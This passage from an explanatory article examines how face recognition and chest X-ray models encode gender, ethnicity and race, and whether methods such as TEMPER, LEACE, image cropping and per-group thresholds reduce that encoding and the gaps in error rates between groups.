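TEMPER is an improvement, but when it hides gender almost completely, it rejects 17.6% of true matches instead of 2.4%. At a stricter false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it accepts 71.0% of true matches, compared with 96.3% for the original templates. Some loss is unavoidable, because a template that identifies everybody also determines their recorded gender. Most of the loss comes from the last few percentage points of protection, so a company that can tolerate an attacker guessing gender correctly 55% of the time loses much less accuracy.

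Much of the protection comes from shortening the templates. Principal component analysis, which uses no gender labels, cut them from 512 numbers to 22 and reduced the best attack's success rate from 96.0% to 58.4%, while the system still accepted 82.3% of true matches. TEMPER, also using 22 numbers, reduced the success rate to 52.2%.

The results for ethnicity are less secure. TEMPER accepted 79.6% of true matches at a setting where the best attack identified ethnicity correctly at most 27.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers trained the attacking classifiers on faces from the same collection as the test faces, the best attack exceeded 27.5% accuracy at every TEMPER setting they tried. At one of the looser settings, its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

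Öztürk and colleagues also compared error rates between groups, using a looser setting than the one that accepted 82.4% of true matches. The best attack on gender was right 57.0% of the time. Women's false match rate was 1.8 times men's with the original templates and 1.1 times men's with TEMPER. In a similar test for ethnicity, the ratio between Asian and Caucasian faces fell from 5.1 to 1.6. However, with TEMPER the system rejected more true matches in every group, and it still rejected them more often for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

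In this study, LEACE, which like blinding defeats only linear classifiers, left the false match rates of women and men almost unchanged. That is consistent with the blinding experiment, in which error rates barely moved. Gaps narrowed with methods that removed more of the gender information. Those methods often also shortened or distorted the templates, so it is hard to tell whether the false match rates became more equal because gender was harder to infer or because the templates held less information of every kind.

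### Cropping X-rays

Developers of medical models can remove parts of the image instead. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* tested cropping chest X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs and masking them, which blacks out everything beyond a margin around the lungs. The researchers trained networks to detect disease using MIMIC-CXR, then tested them on new patients from the same hospital and on CheXpert. They also trained a probe to predict race from each network's embeddings.

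| | Race AUROC, first hospital | Race AUROC, second hospital | Disease AUROC, first hospital | Disease AUROC, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |

Cropping reduced the encoding of race at the second hospital while barely worsening diagnosis, but made no difference at the first. Masking reduced the encoding further at the second hospital but made diagnosis clearly worse. The study calls cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcuts. That is generous for a fall of 0.03 at one of two hospitals, especially as the probe's scores were already low. The study also didn't test whether the networks used race.

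The average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital but rose slightly at the first, from 0.033 to 0.035. Large effects would be surprising, since Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race well from an X-ray after blacking out any ninth of it.

### Separate thresholds for each group

When a model ranks people equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores, developers can equalise its error rates by setting a separate decision threshold for each group, such as 1.5 for group A and 2.0 for group B in the earlier bell-curve example. Advocates argue that a score of 1.7 means something different in each group, so using a single threshold holds the groups to different standards.

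The adjustment is less attractive when only some of the scores are shifted. In the earlier example of crowded templates, raising the crowded group's threshold from 0.40 to 0.46 lowers its false match rate to the other group's. But if two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of 0.7 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher threshold also raises the crowded group's false non-match rate from 0.13% to 0.82%. More members of the group then fail to unlock their own phones, although fewer come under false suspicion.

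To apply such thresholds, a system needs each person's group at the moment of the decision. A hospital may have this in its records, but software matching faces from a street camera would have to infer people's ethnicity first. Wehrli and colleagues accept that separate thresholds make technical sense but doubt that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse. They mention reports of software in China that detects Uyghur faces. Separate thresholds also leave open how to handle people of mixed ancestry and comparisons between faces from two groups.

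A second objection is that the same score would lead to different decisions for people of different races. Under US law this is disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Supporters can reply that a shared cut-off already produces more errors for one group. Which is worse depends partly on the use. Doctors routinely apply different cut-offs to women and men, for example when diagnosing anaemia, but few people would accept a higher pass mark for one race in a hiring test.

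Developers can sometimes avoid the dilemma by adjusting for whatever causes the shift. Lotter sets separate thresholds for bedside and standing X-rays, and Bultygov and colleagues correct for crowded face templates. Neither method requires knowing a person's race.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A correction that works where developers tested it may fail elsewhere. If group B's scores are not shifted upwards at a second hospital, the thresholds of 1.5 for group A and 2.0 for group B will create a gap, with the model detecting 69% of ill patients in group A and only 50% in group B.

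In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained disease models with several methods for reducing demographic shortcuts and tested them on data from other hospitals. The models that were fairest on data like the training data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded less about patients' demographics tended to be fairer there.

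This finding gives developers a reason to reduce encoding even when it does not seem to affect a model's decisions at their own hospital. A link between race and disease in one hospital's records may be weaker or reversed in another's, and a model that encodes race less strongly is less likely to carry the link over. But the finding is a tendency across many models and may not hold for a particular one, so a hospital that buys a model still has to compare the model's errors between groups of its own patients.
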